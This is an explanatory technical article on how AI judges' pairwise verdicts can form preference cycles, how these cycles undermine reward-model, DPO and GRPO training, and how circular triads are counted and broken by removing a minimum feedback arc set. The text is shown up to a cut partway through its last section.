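# Filtering Cyclic Preferences out of AI Judges' Pairwise Verdicts

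## How an AI judge's verdicts form a graph, and why cycles harm training

Filtering cyclic preferences cleans the training data that AI judges produce. An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. When the judge compares three or more responses to one prompt, its verdicts can form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking of the three agrees with all three verdicts. Most methods for training on pairwise verdicts assume that a ranking exists, so a developer who finds a cycle has to delete a verdict, average over the whole set, drop the prompt, or switch to a method that needs no ranking.

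### From a prompt to a training signal

An AI judge's verdicts matter because they supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a family of training methods. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences. In its own experiments on a summarization task, people preferred the model trained on AI verdicts to the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human ratings to the starting model 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. By the paper's estimate, AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

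Pairwise comparison has since become the judge's usual task. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard in RLAIF and names Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the models whose developers relied on it. The developer samples a group of responses to one prompt from the model in training (the "policy" in reinforcement learning). The judge receives the prompt and two of the responses, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The developer repeats this for every pair. A group of G responses has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so five responses need ten comparisons and eight need 28.

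A developer can store each verdict as a pair, with one chosen and one rejected response, and fit a reward model to the pairs. A reward model is a network that gives every response a single number, its reward. The usual link between rewards and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

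Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which approaches zero as the chosen response's lead grows. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, applies the same loss to the policy itself. A response's implicit reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the probability that the policy now gives the response divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it.

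Verdicts can also become rewards on the spot, while the policy is still generating responses. The common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of responses, gives each a reward, and converts the rewards into group-relative advantages:

advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's mean) / (the group's standard deviation + δ)

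Training raises the probability of responses whose rewards are above the group's mean, which have a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of those below it. The formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes the small constant δ to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and used a reward model to score each one separately. A judge would have to give 2,016 verdicts to compare every pair among 64 responses, which is one reason to keep groups small when the reward comes from comparisons.

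The simplest reward to build from pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a response wins, with a tie counted as half a win. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, introduced win rates to GRPO for image generators. They objected to scoring images individually because scores within a group are often very close, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation exaggerates trivial differences. Scores of 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as scores of 1, 5 and 9. Win rates do not really remove this effect. If a judge ranks three responses consistently and without ties, their win rates are 0, ½ and 1, which give the same advantages however close the responses are in quality. Wang and colleagues also make a better argument, that picking the better of two similar candidates is more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated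 score. But that argument applies to single verdicts, and a win rate combines several, which may contradict one another.

### Asking in both orders

The order in which a judge sees two responses can affect its verdict, an error called position bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured it by sampling two similar answers to each question and asking each judge to compare them twice, swapping their order the second time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and mostly favored the first answer in the rest. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on summaries with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, tending to favor the first summary, while the smallest did so in 56%, tending to favor the second.

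Position bias alone can produce a cycle. Suppose a judge always chose the first response, regardless of content, and the developer happened to show it A before B, B before C, and C before A. It would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Zheng and colleagues suggested a conservative remedy. The developer shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders, counts a win only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise records a tie. This doubles the number of calls to the judge. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judges, describes swapping the order as widely adopted for producing training data.

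It is unclear how much position bias remains in newer judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But each test pair consisted of two identical responses, which is an easy case. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges also returned ties on identical answers, while GPT-4 changed its verdict on about a third of the pairs that were merely similar. Position bias is strongest when the gap in quality is small, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and several samples from one policy will often be close in quality. Some models built for judging still depend heavily on order. In tests reported in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026),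 changing the order moved the result of one such judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on an instruction-following benchmark.

A tie is not the only way to handle a disagreement between the two orders:

- Lee and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over both orders, which gives soft labels such as 60 to 40.
- *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random. If chance decides all three pairs among three responses, the result is a circle one time in four.
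- *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), where the judge compares recorded trajectories of a learning agent, discards the pair. Early in training the judge could hardly tell the trajectories apart, and keeping such pairs as ties damaged the reward model.

### Verdicts as a graph

Cycles are easier to study when the verdicts are drawn as a graph. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a preference graph in which each response is a node and an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser. Liu and colleagues draw no arrow for a tie. If the judge has compared every pair and every pair has a winner, the graph is called a tournament, after round-robin tournaments in sport.

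Verdicts are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A cycle is a chain of verdicts that leads from a response back to itself, such as A → B → C → A. A tournament without cycles is transitive and fits exactly one ranking, in which each response beats every response ranked below it, so the win counts run G − 1, G − 2 and so on to 0. When ties are allowed, verdicts can fail to be transitive without forming a cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, the graph has no cycle, and the ranking A, B, C agrees with both of its arrows.

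Liu and colleagues report cycles in 5–9% of evaluations with recent judges. Researchers disagree about whether a cycle is noise or a sign that the responses have no single order of quality, but the training calculation is the same in either case.

### What three cyclic labels do to the loss and the reward

If we fit Bradley-Terry rewards to the labels A over B, B over C and C over A, the three reward differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) sum to zero whatever the rewards are. The loss on a pair with difference d is log(1 + e^(−d)). This curve is strictly convex (it bends upwards everywhere), so the average loss over the three pairs is at least the loss at the average difference. Since the average difference is zero, the average loss is at least log(1 + 1) = log 2, about 0.693, and only equal rewards reach that minimum.

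A reward model that gives both responses in every pair an equal chance of winning has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per pair. Ranking the three responses in any order makes the average loss higher. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C agree with the labels A over B and B over C, at a loss of 0.31 each, but the label C over A then adds a loss of 2.13, which raises the average to 0.92. If the third label had been A over C, the model could have brought the loss arbitrarily close to zero by spreading the rewards further apart.

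The same cancellation occurs in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes have the same weight, which grows as the policy's implicit rewards favor the rejected response more strongly. When training starts from the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, so the three pairs have equal weights. Each of A, B and C is chosen once and rejected once, so the pushes cancel exactly and the three labels don't change the policy.

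Later in training the effect can be worse than nothing. Suppose the policy has learned from other data to put A above B and B above C, with implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The relative weights of the three labels are now 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88. The pushes on B still cancel, but A goes down and C goes up, and on these labels alone that continues until the three are level again. If A really is the best response, the cycle has undone correct learning. (The cancellation is exact only if the three pairs enter the same update. In separate batches they pull the policy first one way and then another.)

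Equal rewards are correct if the three responses are equally good. But a reward model cannot represent a cycle any other way, because it gives each response a single number, and numbers can always be ranked, with ties at most. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) therefore concludes that the standard pipeline, with its one reward per response, is fundamentally unsuited to handling intransitive preferences robustly.

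GRPO gives the same result with simpler arithmetic. In a group of only A, B and C, each response wins one comparison and loses one. All three win rates are ½, so the mean is ½ and every reward minus the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but δ keeps the division defined, and all three advantages are zero. The developer has paid for three comparisons, or six calls with both orders, and the verdicts give the policy no direction. Three ties would have produced the same rewards, so win rates alone don't show whether the judge contradicted itself or saw no difference between the responses.

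### Five responses and one wrong verdict

In a larger group, a cycle usually removes only part of the order. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with five responses whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. The judge compares all ten pairs and makes one mistake, picking E over B.

| Response | Beats | Loses to | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | none | 4 |
| B | C, D | A, E | 2 |
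| C | D, E | A, B | 2 |
| D | E | A, B, C | 1 |
| E | B | A, C, D | 1 |

A judge without errors would have produced win counts of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The wrong verdict moves one win from B to E, so B's win rate drops from 75% to 50% and E's rises from 0% to 25%. The average stays at 50% because each comparison produces exactly one win, so a win given to the wrong response is taken from the right one. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze rewards of this kind in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* and show that GRPO then trains every response to beat the rest of its group in a zero-sum contest.

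The mistake also affects the ranking of responses that were not part of it. C and D have the correct win counts, but C now ties with B and D ties with E, even though the judge compared both pairs directly and correctly picked B over C and D over E.

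## Detecting and counting cycles and inconsistent triads

The smallest cycle a preference graph can contain is a circular triad, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a tournament, a developer only needs to look for circular triads, because every longer cycle contains one. In the cycle A → B → C → D → A, for example, the judge has also compared A with C. If C won, then A, B and C form a circular triad, and if A won, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces a cycle of any length to a circular triad.

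### Counting circular triads

M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith showed in 1940 how to count circular triads without listing them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply the formula to language models that rank people for housing aid and emergency care. If there are n responses and response i wins w_i of its comparisons, then

circular triads = C(n, 3) − Σ C(w_i, 2)

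where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three responses from n, and C(w, 2) = w(w − 1)/2. The formula works because every triad that is not circular has exactly one response that beats the other two. A response with w wins plays that part once for each pair of responses it has beaten, so the sum counts all the transitive triads, and the rest are circular.

In the five-response example, where the judge wrongly picks E over B, the win counts are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so the remaining 2 of the 10 triads are circular. They are B → C → E → B and B → D → E → B.

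A count of 2 means little without the size of the group. Kendall and Babington Smith therefore compared it with the largest number possible:

coefficient of consistence = 1 − (circular triads / maximum)

The maximum number of circular triads is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. A tournament reaches it when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. For five responses, the maximum is 5, reached when each response has two wins, so the coefficient in the example is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

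That is a low coefficient for a judge that got nine out of ten verdicts right. A judge that flipped coins would average 0.5 on five responses and 0.3 on eight, and its average would approach zero only in large groups. A coefficient of 0.6 is therefore barely better than chance for five responses but far better for 500.

The number of circular triads also depends on which verdict is wrong. In a tournament that is otherwise correct, reversing the verdict between two responses that are d places apart creates d − 1 circular triads, one for each response ranked between them. E over B is three places off and creates two. If the judge had picked E over A instead, there would be three. Picking C over B would have created none, since the verdicts would then fit the ranking A, C, B, D, E and the coefficient would be 1. Four of the ten pairs in the example are neighbors like B and C, and no cycle detector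 can find a lone mistake on any of them.

In large groups, a developer may not be able to run every comparison. Pokharel and colleagues had their judges compare a random 40% of the pairs. A triad is then complete with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The share of circular triads among the complete ones is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full tournament.

### Finding the responses that a cycle connects

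The triad count works only for tournaments. When a judge declares ties, a graph can contain a cycle without a circular triad. For example, B → C → D → E → B is such a cycle if B ties with D and C ties with E. Cycles in the general case are usually detected with Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which finds the strongly connected components of a graph. These are the largest sets of responses in which each can be reached from every other by following arrows. If each pair has at most one arrow, a component with more than one response always contains a cycle.

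Tarjan's algorithm follows arrows as far as they go before turning back. It numbers the responses in the order it first visits them and puts each on a stack. It also gives each response a "low-link", which starts as the response's own number and drops whenever the search finds a way back to an earlier response still on the stack. When the search finishes with a response whose low-link still equals its number, the algorithm removes that response and everything above it from the stack as one component.

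In the example, the search could visit A, B, C, D and E in that order and number them 0 to 4. E's only arrow leads to B, which is number 1 and still on the stack, so E's low-link becomes 1. D, C and B get the same low-link as the search backtracks. B's low-link equals its own number, so B, C, D and E come off the stack together, and A then comes off alone. The running time is proportional to the number of responses plus the number of arrows, which is negligible next to the time the judge takes to produce its verdicts.

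Liu and colleagues build their cycle incidence rate on this test:

cycle incidence rate = (prompts whose graph contains a cycle / all prompts) × 100%

The rate needs no human labels, but it is coarse, because a group with one circular triad counts the same as a group with ten. It also depends on the number of responses, so Liu and colleagues always measure it with four. They use RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one good and three worse responses to each prompt. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. About 92% of all comparisons had a winner.

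*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for cleaning the data that trains judges, measures non-transitivity as the share of all responses, pooled across prompts, that are in cyclic components. In the example, a single wrong verdict puts four of the five responses (80%) in a cyclic component, although three of those four (B, C and D) are in the right order relative to one another.

They add a second measure, structural entropy, which is meant to capture how far a graph is from a clear ranking. Yu and colleagues draw arrows from loser to winner and work with the number of arrows coming in, which is simply the number of wins. Let W be the total number of wins in the graph, W_j the wins of all the responses in component j, and w_v the wins of response v. Let g_j be the wins of component j over responses outside it, except that a win of one single-response component over another does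 not count. Then

H = − Σ_j (g_j / W) log₂(W_j / W) − Σ_j (W_j / W) Σ_v (w_v / W_j) log₂(w_v / W_j)

where the inner sum runs over the responses in component j. Dividing H by log₂ n gives the normalized entropy. In the example W is 10. Component {A} has four wins, all over the other component, and contributes −0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.53. Component {B, C, D, E} has six wins, split 2, 2, 1 and 1, and contributes 0.6 × 1.92 = 1.15. The total is 1.68, and dividing by log₂ 5 gives 0.72. Without the wrong verdict every component would have a single response and the entropy would be exactly zero.

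The entropy therefore changes about as abruptly as the share of responses in cyclic components. It also doesn't distinguish contradiction from indecision. Yu and colleagues represent a tie as a pair of arrows, one in each direction, so five responses that all tie with one another form one component with equal win counts. Its entropy is 1, the maximum. The share of responses in cyclic components is zero for the same graph, because that measure excludes components in which every pair is tied.

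### What chance alone would produce

A measured rate of circular triads is hard to interpret without knowing the rate that independent errors would produce. Suppose each verdict is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the true order of three responses is A, B, C. The triad is circular if the judge gets both neighboring pairs right and wrongly picks C over A, which has probability p²(1 − p), or gets both neighboring pairs wrong and correctly picks A over C, which has probability p(1 − p)². These sum to p(1 − p), which is 9% for a judge with 90% accuracy, 16% at 80%, and 25% for coin flips.

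The chance of at least one cycle in a group grows much faster. A tournament has no cycle exactly when it matches one of the n! possible rankings. A ranking that reverses m of the N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs comes about with probability p^(N − m) × (1 − p)^m. Summing over all rankings gives a compact product:

P(no cycle) = p^N × (1 + r) × (1 + r + r²) × … × (1 + r + … + r^(n − 1)), where r = (1 − p)/p

The table shows the resulting chance that a group contains a cycle.

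| Responses | Accuracy 95% | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 80% | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 14% | 25% | 43% | 63% |
| 5 | 26% | 45% | 69% | 88% |
| 8 | 65% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Simulations by Liu and colleagues fit this pattern. When 90% of verdicts were correct, 94.7% of their graphs with 8 to 12 responses contained a cycle. An accuracy of 80% is realistic for a strong judge on difficult pairs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with the reference preference on 81.1% of 7,000 pairs.

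Yet real judges produce far fewer cycles than their accuracy would suggest. With the prompt that Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 85.7% and a cycle incidence rate of 6.7%. Independent errors at that accuracy would put a cycle in 34% of four-response groups. Ties explain part of the gap. They remove arrows, and if the accuracy figure counts them as errors, the judge may have been right in about 93% of the comparisons it decided. But even then at least 14% of the groups should have contained a cycle. (The accuracy covers only the comparisons between the good response and the three worse ones, so this is a rough check.)

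The missing cycles suggest that errors are not independent. Some are probably swaps of responses ranked next to each other, which create no cycles. Others may be consistent with one another. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response makes many mistakes but produces no cycles.

There is good evidence that judges give inconsistent verdicts mostly on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of pairs in the quarter that teachers ranked closest together and for 96% in the quarter they ranked furthest apart.

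Pokharel and colleagues model errors that become rarer with distance in this way. They assume a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced strengths, so a judge often confuses neighbors but almost never confuses distant items. Circular triads then arise almost only among near neighbors. Their number grows in proportion to the number of items, n, while the total number of triads grows with n³, so the circular share shrinks roughly as 1/n².

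In Pokharel and colleagues' real data, the share stayed flat as n grew. It would have done so whether or not language models' errors follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, because the researchers varied n by drawing random subsets of one set of people. The flat share therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the errors do not follow that pattern.

The share of circular triads in a random subset of items equals, on average, the share in the whole set, whatever errors the judge makes. So comparing every pair among 30 randomly chosen items estimates the share for a set of hundreds.

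### Ties and the violations they cause

Once ties are allowed, a triad can be inconsistent in more than one way. Brocai and Becker distinguish three patterns:

| Pattern | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Cyclic | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Mixed | A beats B, B beats C, A ties with C |
| Inequality | A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C |

The inequality pattern isn't necessarily a mistake. If B is slightly worse than A and C is slightly worse than B, a judge may be unable to tell A from B or B from C but still detect that A is better than C.

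Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count all three patterns as violations, classing the mixed pattern as "circular". They treat disagreements between the two orders as ties. They measure the share of subsets of k responses that contain at least one violation. For GPT-4o, this share was 11.70% with subsets of four, which contain four triads, and 24.33% with subsets of five, which contain ten. Most of the violations came from ties (85–90%, according to Brocai and Becker's account of the study).

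TrustJudge, proposed by Wang and colleagues, reduces violations by settling such ties. For each outcome (win, loss or tie), it adds the judge's probabilities from the two orders, then picks the outcome with the largest sum. Suppose the judge gives A 70% and B 20% when A comes first, and A 40% and B 50% when B comes first. The verdicts disagree, so the ordinary rule records a tie. TrustJudge records a win for A, because the sums are 110 for A and 70 for B. With this rule, GPT-4o's violation rate on subsets of five fell from 24.33% to 6.01%.

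An alternative version keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, meaning that the judge model assigns the text a higher average probability per token. On subsets of four, it cut GPT-4o's rate from 11.70% to 4.48%, compared with 2.83% for the summed probabilities. Summing the probabilities also raised agreement with the reference labels from 78.67% to 81.51%. That gain is less impressive than it looks because the scoring counted every tie as wrong when the reference label had a winner, so breaking ties on those pairs could only raise the score.

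A developer can also lower the cycle rate by encouraging ties. Two of the prompts that Liu and colleagues tested on Qwen3-32B list the same criteria in the same order. One has the judge find a clear winner whenever possible, and the other has it declare a tie whenever there is any doubt. The second prompt cut the cycle incidence rate from 5.7% to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 82.0% to 76.8%. A low rate may therefore mean only that the judge avoided difficult decisions.

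Tie rates vary widely between studies. GPT-5's tie rate was 3.9% in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), where models judged which text was more relevant to a search, tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45%. Brocai and Becker's weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, contradicted itself between the two orders on 78% of the school texts, and each contradiction amounts to a tie.

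How a study draws ties can affect its measure of inconsistency more than the judge's behavior does. Suppose a judge ties every pair of neighbors in the ranking A, B, C, D, E and gets the other six pairs right. Liu and colleagues' rule draws no arrows for ties, so the graph has no cycle. Yu and colleagues' rule draws two-way arrows for ties, which lead from E back up to A one step at a time, so all five responses form one component and the share of responses in cyclic components is 100%.

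### Measured rates

Two more studies from 2026 measured circular triads directly. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare every pair of eight summaries for each of 30 documents, three times per pair. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triads were circular, depending on the judge, but 33–50% of documents had at least one circular triad. On fluency, where the summaries differed little, that share reached 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. In the worst case, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triads on a single document were circular. That is 17 circular triads, when the maximum possible is 20, and more than coin flips would produce on average.

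*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Its test applies only to triads in which the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B wins or loses both comparisons, the third verdict cannot close a cycle, and the triad counts as untestable.

| Study | Judge | Group size | What the rate counts | Treatment of ties | Rate |
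|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 | graphs with a cycle | no arrow | 64% (programming), 38% (mathematics) |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | graphs with a cycle | no arrow | 5.0%, 8.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | up to 14 | responses in cyclic components | two-way arrow | 67.96% |
| Wang and colleagues, TrustJudge study | GPT-4o | subsets of 4 and 5 | subsets with any violation | count towards violations | 11.70%, 24.33% |
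| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | 3 | circular triads among testable ones | no ties in the test | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four judges, on coherence | 8 | circular triads | three queries per pair | 0.8–4.1% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | three models with 7–8 billion parameters | 325–698 | circular triads, from coefficients of 0.79–0.93 | prompt allows ties, formula does not | about 2–5% |
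| Brocai and Becker | six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini | 200 | cyclic, mixed and inequality triads | disagreement between orders is a tie | 0.0%, 0–4.9%, 3.6–29.3% |

The rates in the last column range from zero to 68%, but much of that spread comes from differences in how they were measured. The number of responses per graph accounts for most of the difference between Hu and colleagues' 2024 figures and Liu and colleagues' more recent ones. If errors were independent, a judge that produces cycles in 38% of ten-response graphs would produce them in about 4% of four-response graphs, and a rate of 64% would fall to 8%. The rates for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are within or just outside that 4% to 8% range, so the drop from 64% to 5% is not evidence that judges have become more consistent.

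Most of the rates are close together once converted to shares of all triads. A four-response tournament with a cycle has one or two circular triads out of four, so GPT-5.2's 5.0% corresponds to roughly 1–3% of triads and DeepSeek-V3.2's 8.2% to 2–4%. Hu and colleagues' figures correspond to about 1% and 3% if errors are independent. The rates in *LFQA-HP-1M* look high because random verdicts would fail its test 50% of the time but make only 25% of all triads circular. Its rates correspond to between 1.6% and 5.7% of all triads if the comparisons are in random order and the total excludes untestable triads.

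Brocai and Becker (September 2026) report the most recent and lowest rate, finding no cyclic triads for any judge on either of two sets of texts. Their percentages are all consistent with samples of about 240 and 225 triads, so they could easily have missed a true rate of 1%. Their design also makes cycles unlikely, because a win counts only if the judge prefers the same text in both orders, which turns most doubtful verdicts into ties. Their 200 texts differ widely in quality, whereas responses sampled from one policy are often similar.

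A low cycle rate also doesn't show that a judge's ranking is repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues ran each judge twice. Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar rankings across the two runs on all four datasets, yet it had the lowest coefficient of consistence on three of them. A judge can repeat the same contradictions in every run, and a judge that followed a new random ranking in each run would have a perfect coefficient.

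## Breaking cycles by removing the fewest verdicts

A developer can keep a prompt whose verdicts form a cycle by deleting verdicts until no cycle is left. Every deletion risks losing a correct verdict, so the usual aim is to delete as few as possible. A set of verdicts whose removal leaves no cycle is called a feedback arc set, and a smallest such set is a minimum feedback arc set. Once a minimum set is removed, the remaining verdicts form a maximum acyclic subgraph, the largest part of the preference graph that fits a single ranking, so finding either one gives the other.

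In the five-response example, where the judge wrongly picks E over B, there are three cycles: B → C → E → B, B → D → E → B and B → C → D → E → B. The only arrow in all three is E → B, so the minimum feedback arc set contains only that false verdict. The nine remaining arrows fit only the true ranking, A, B, C, D, E.

Any ranking of the responses produces a feedback arc set. If we write the responses from left to right in ranked order and delete every arrow that points left, no cycles remain. Every minimum feedback arc set can be produced this way, so the task is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts.

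The size of the minimum set also measures a judge's inconsistency, and does so more finely than the cycle incidence rate. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare each model's graph with 50 graphs that have the same pairs but arrows pointing in random directions.

Reversing the verdicts in a minimum set, instead of deleting them, also removes the cycles and leaves every pair with a verdict. Liu and colleagues prefer deletion because the method sometimes selects a correct verdict for removal, and reversing it would add a false verdict to the training data, while deleting it loses only some information.

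### Exact search

Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, even when the graph is a tournament, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large graph. But this matters little for the groups that developers use in training. Eight responses have only 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second.

An even faster exact method builds the ranking from the top. For every subset of responses that could fill the top places, it stores the smallest number of verdicts between its members that any order of them contradicts. Adding a response below the subset contradicts one more verdict for each member that the new response beat. Eight responses require 1,024 such additions, and 20 responses require about 10 million. The developer can also rank each strongly connected component separately, since an arrow between two components is never part of a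 cycle. In the example, that leaves the 24 orders of B, C, D and E to check.

### Why the fewest contradictions

Suppose again that errors are independent and each verdict is correct with probability p. If the judge is better than chance, the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts is the maximum-likelihood ranking. Each verdict that a ranking contradicts multiplies the probability of the whole set of verdicts under that ranking by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1.

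Liu and colleagues give a slightly different justification, based on the work of John Kemeny and Colin Mallows. Kemeny proposed in 1959 that a group of voters who each rank the same candidates should adopt the ranking with the smallest total number of pairwise disagreements with theirs. If each arrow's weight is the number of voters who prefer one candidate to the other, Kemeny's ranking is the one whose backward arrows have the least total weight. Mallows had described a matching noise model in 1957. It starts from a true ranking and gives every other ranking a probability that shrinks exponentially with distance:

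P(ranking) = e^(−β × d) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, β sets how fast the probability falls as d grows, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the voters' rankings come independently from this model, Kemeny's ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true one.

The Mallows model does not fit a judge that compares pairs separately, because it generates only complete rankings and so never produces a cycle. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) explains that if we take tournaments with independent errors and keep only those without a cycle, we get the Mallows model. Its β is then the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy, or about 2.2 for 90% accuracy. Excluding cycles has a large effect when there are many items. Under the Mallows model, the best item's chance of coming first stays fixed as the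 number of items, n, grows, while with independent errors its chance of having the most wins shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The most likely ranking can still be wrong. If all 120 rankings of the five responses are equally likely before the verdicts, the ranking A, B, C, D, E has a 49% probability after the ten verdicts when the judge is 90% accurate, and 23% when the judge is 80% accurate. Seven other rankings contradict only two verdicts. One of them is A, C, D, E, B, in which B is the worst response and the judge was wrong to pick it over C and D. We can be more confident that the verdict E over B is false than that the whole ranking is right. The probability that this verdict is false is 78% at 90% accuracy and 65% at 80%.

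More computing power does not remove this uncertainty. In *Noisy sorting without resampling* (2007), Braverman and Mossel point out that one noisy verdict per pair is not enough to recover the exact order of a large set. But they show that, with high probability, the best-fitting ranking misplaces items by only a constant number of places on average, and none by more than a constant multiple of log n. They also give an algorithm that, when errors are random, finds this ranking in polynomial time with high probability, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

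### The greedy heuristic

Both of the main methods that clean AI judges' graphs use a shortcut that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993. The heuristic builds a ranking from both ends:

1. If a response has no wins among those still unplaced, put it in the lowest free place.
2. If a response has no losses among those still unplaced, put it in the highest free place.
3. If neither kind exists, take the response with the largest number of wins minus losses and put it in the highest free place.

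After each step, the heuristic ignores the placed response and recounts. When it has placed them all, it deletes the backward arrows.

In the example, A has no losses and goes first. Among the other four, each has at least one win and one loss. B and C each have two wins and one loss, so they tie at +1, while D and E are at −1. The rules do not determine whether to take B or C.

If the heuristic takes B, then C, D and E have no cycle among them and fall into place. The result is the true ranking, and the only deletion is E over B. If it takes C, the remaining responses form the cycle B → D → E → B, in which all three tie at zero. Each choice leads to two deletions:

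| First choice | Next choice | Final ranking | Deleted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | none needed | A, B, C, D, E | E over B |
| C | B | A, C, B, D, E | B over C, E over B |
| C | D | A, C, D, E, B | B over C, B over D |
| C | E | A, C, E, B, D | B over C, D over E |

In the last two rows, the heuristic keeps the false verdict and deletes two correct ones. In the third row, it moves B, the second-best response, to the bottom. If ties are broken at random, the heuristic deletes only the false verdict half the time and only correct verdicts a third of the time. An implementation that breaks ties by taking the first response in its list would get the example right, but only because B happens to come before C.

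Liu and colleagues' diagram of the method shows an even simpler version, which sorts all responses once by wins minus losses. In the example, this leaves B tied with C and D tied with E, so only one of the four ways to break the ties gives the true ranking.

The heuristic's guarantee is weak. In a graph with m arrows and n responses, it deletes at most m/2 − n/6 arrows, which allows four deletions in a five-response tournament. It usually deletes far fewer. Liu and colleagues report that it takes less than a millisecond for groups of up to eight responses, while the judge takes 1–10 seconds to produce its verdicts. But exact search also takes negligible time compared with the judge at this size, so there is little reason to accept the heuristic's unnecessary deletions.

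### When a cycle gives no hint

Exact search cannot determine which verdicts to remove if several smallest sets exist. The simplest case is a lone circular triad, A → B → C → A, where removing any one of the three verdicts breaks the cycle. The three possible resulting rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) each contradict one verdict, and the graph provides no basis for choosing among them.

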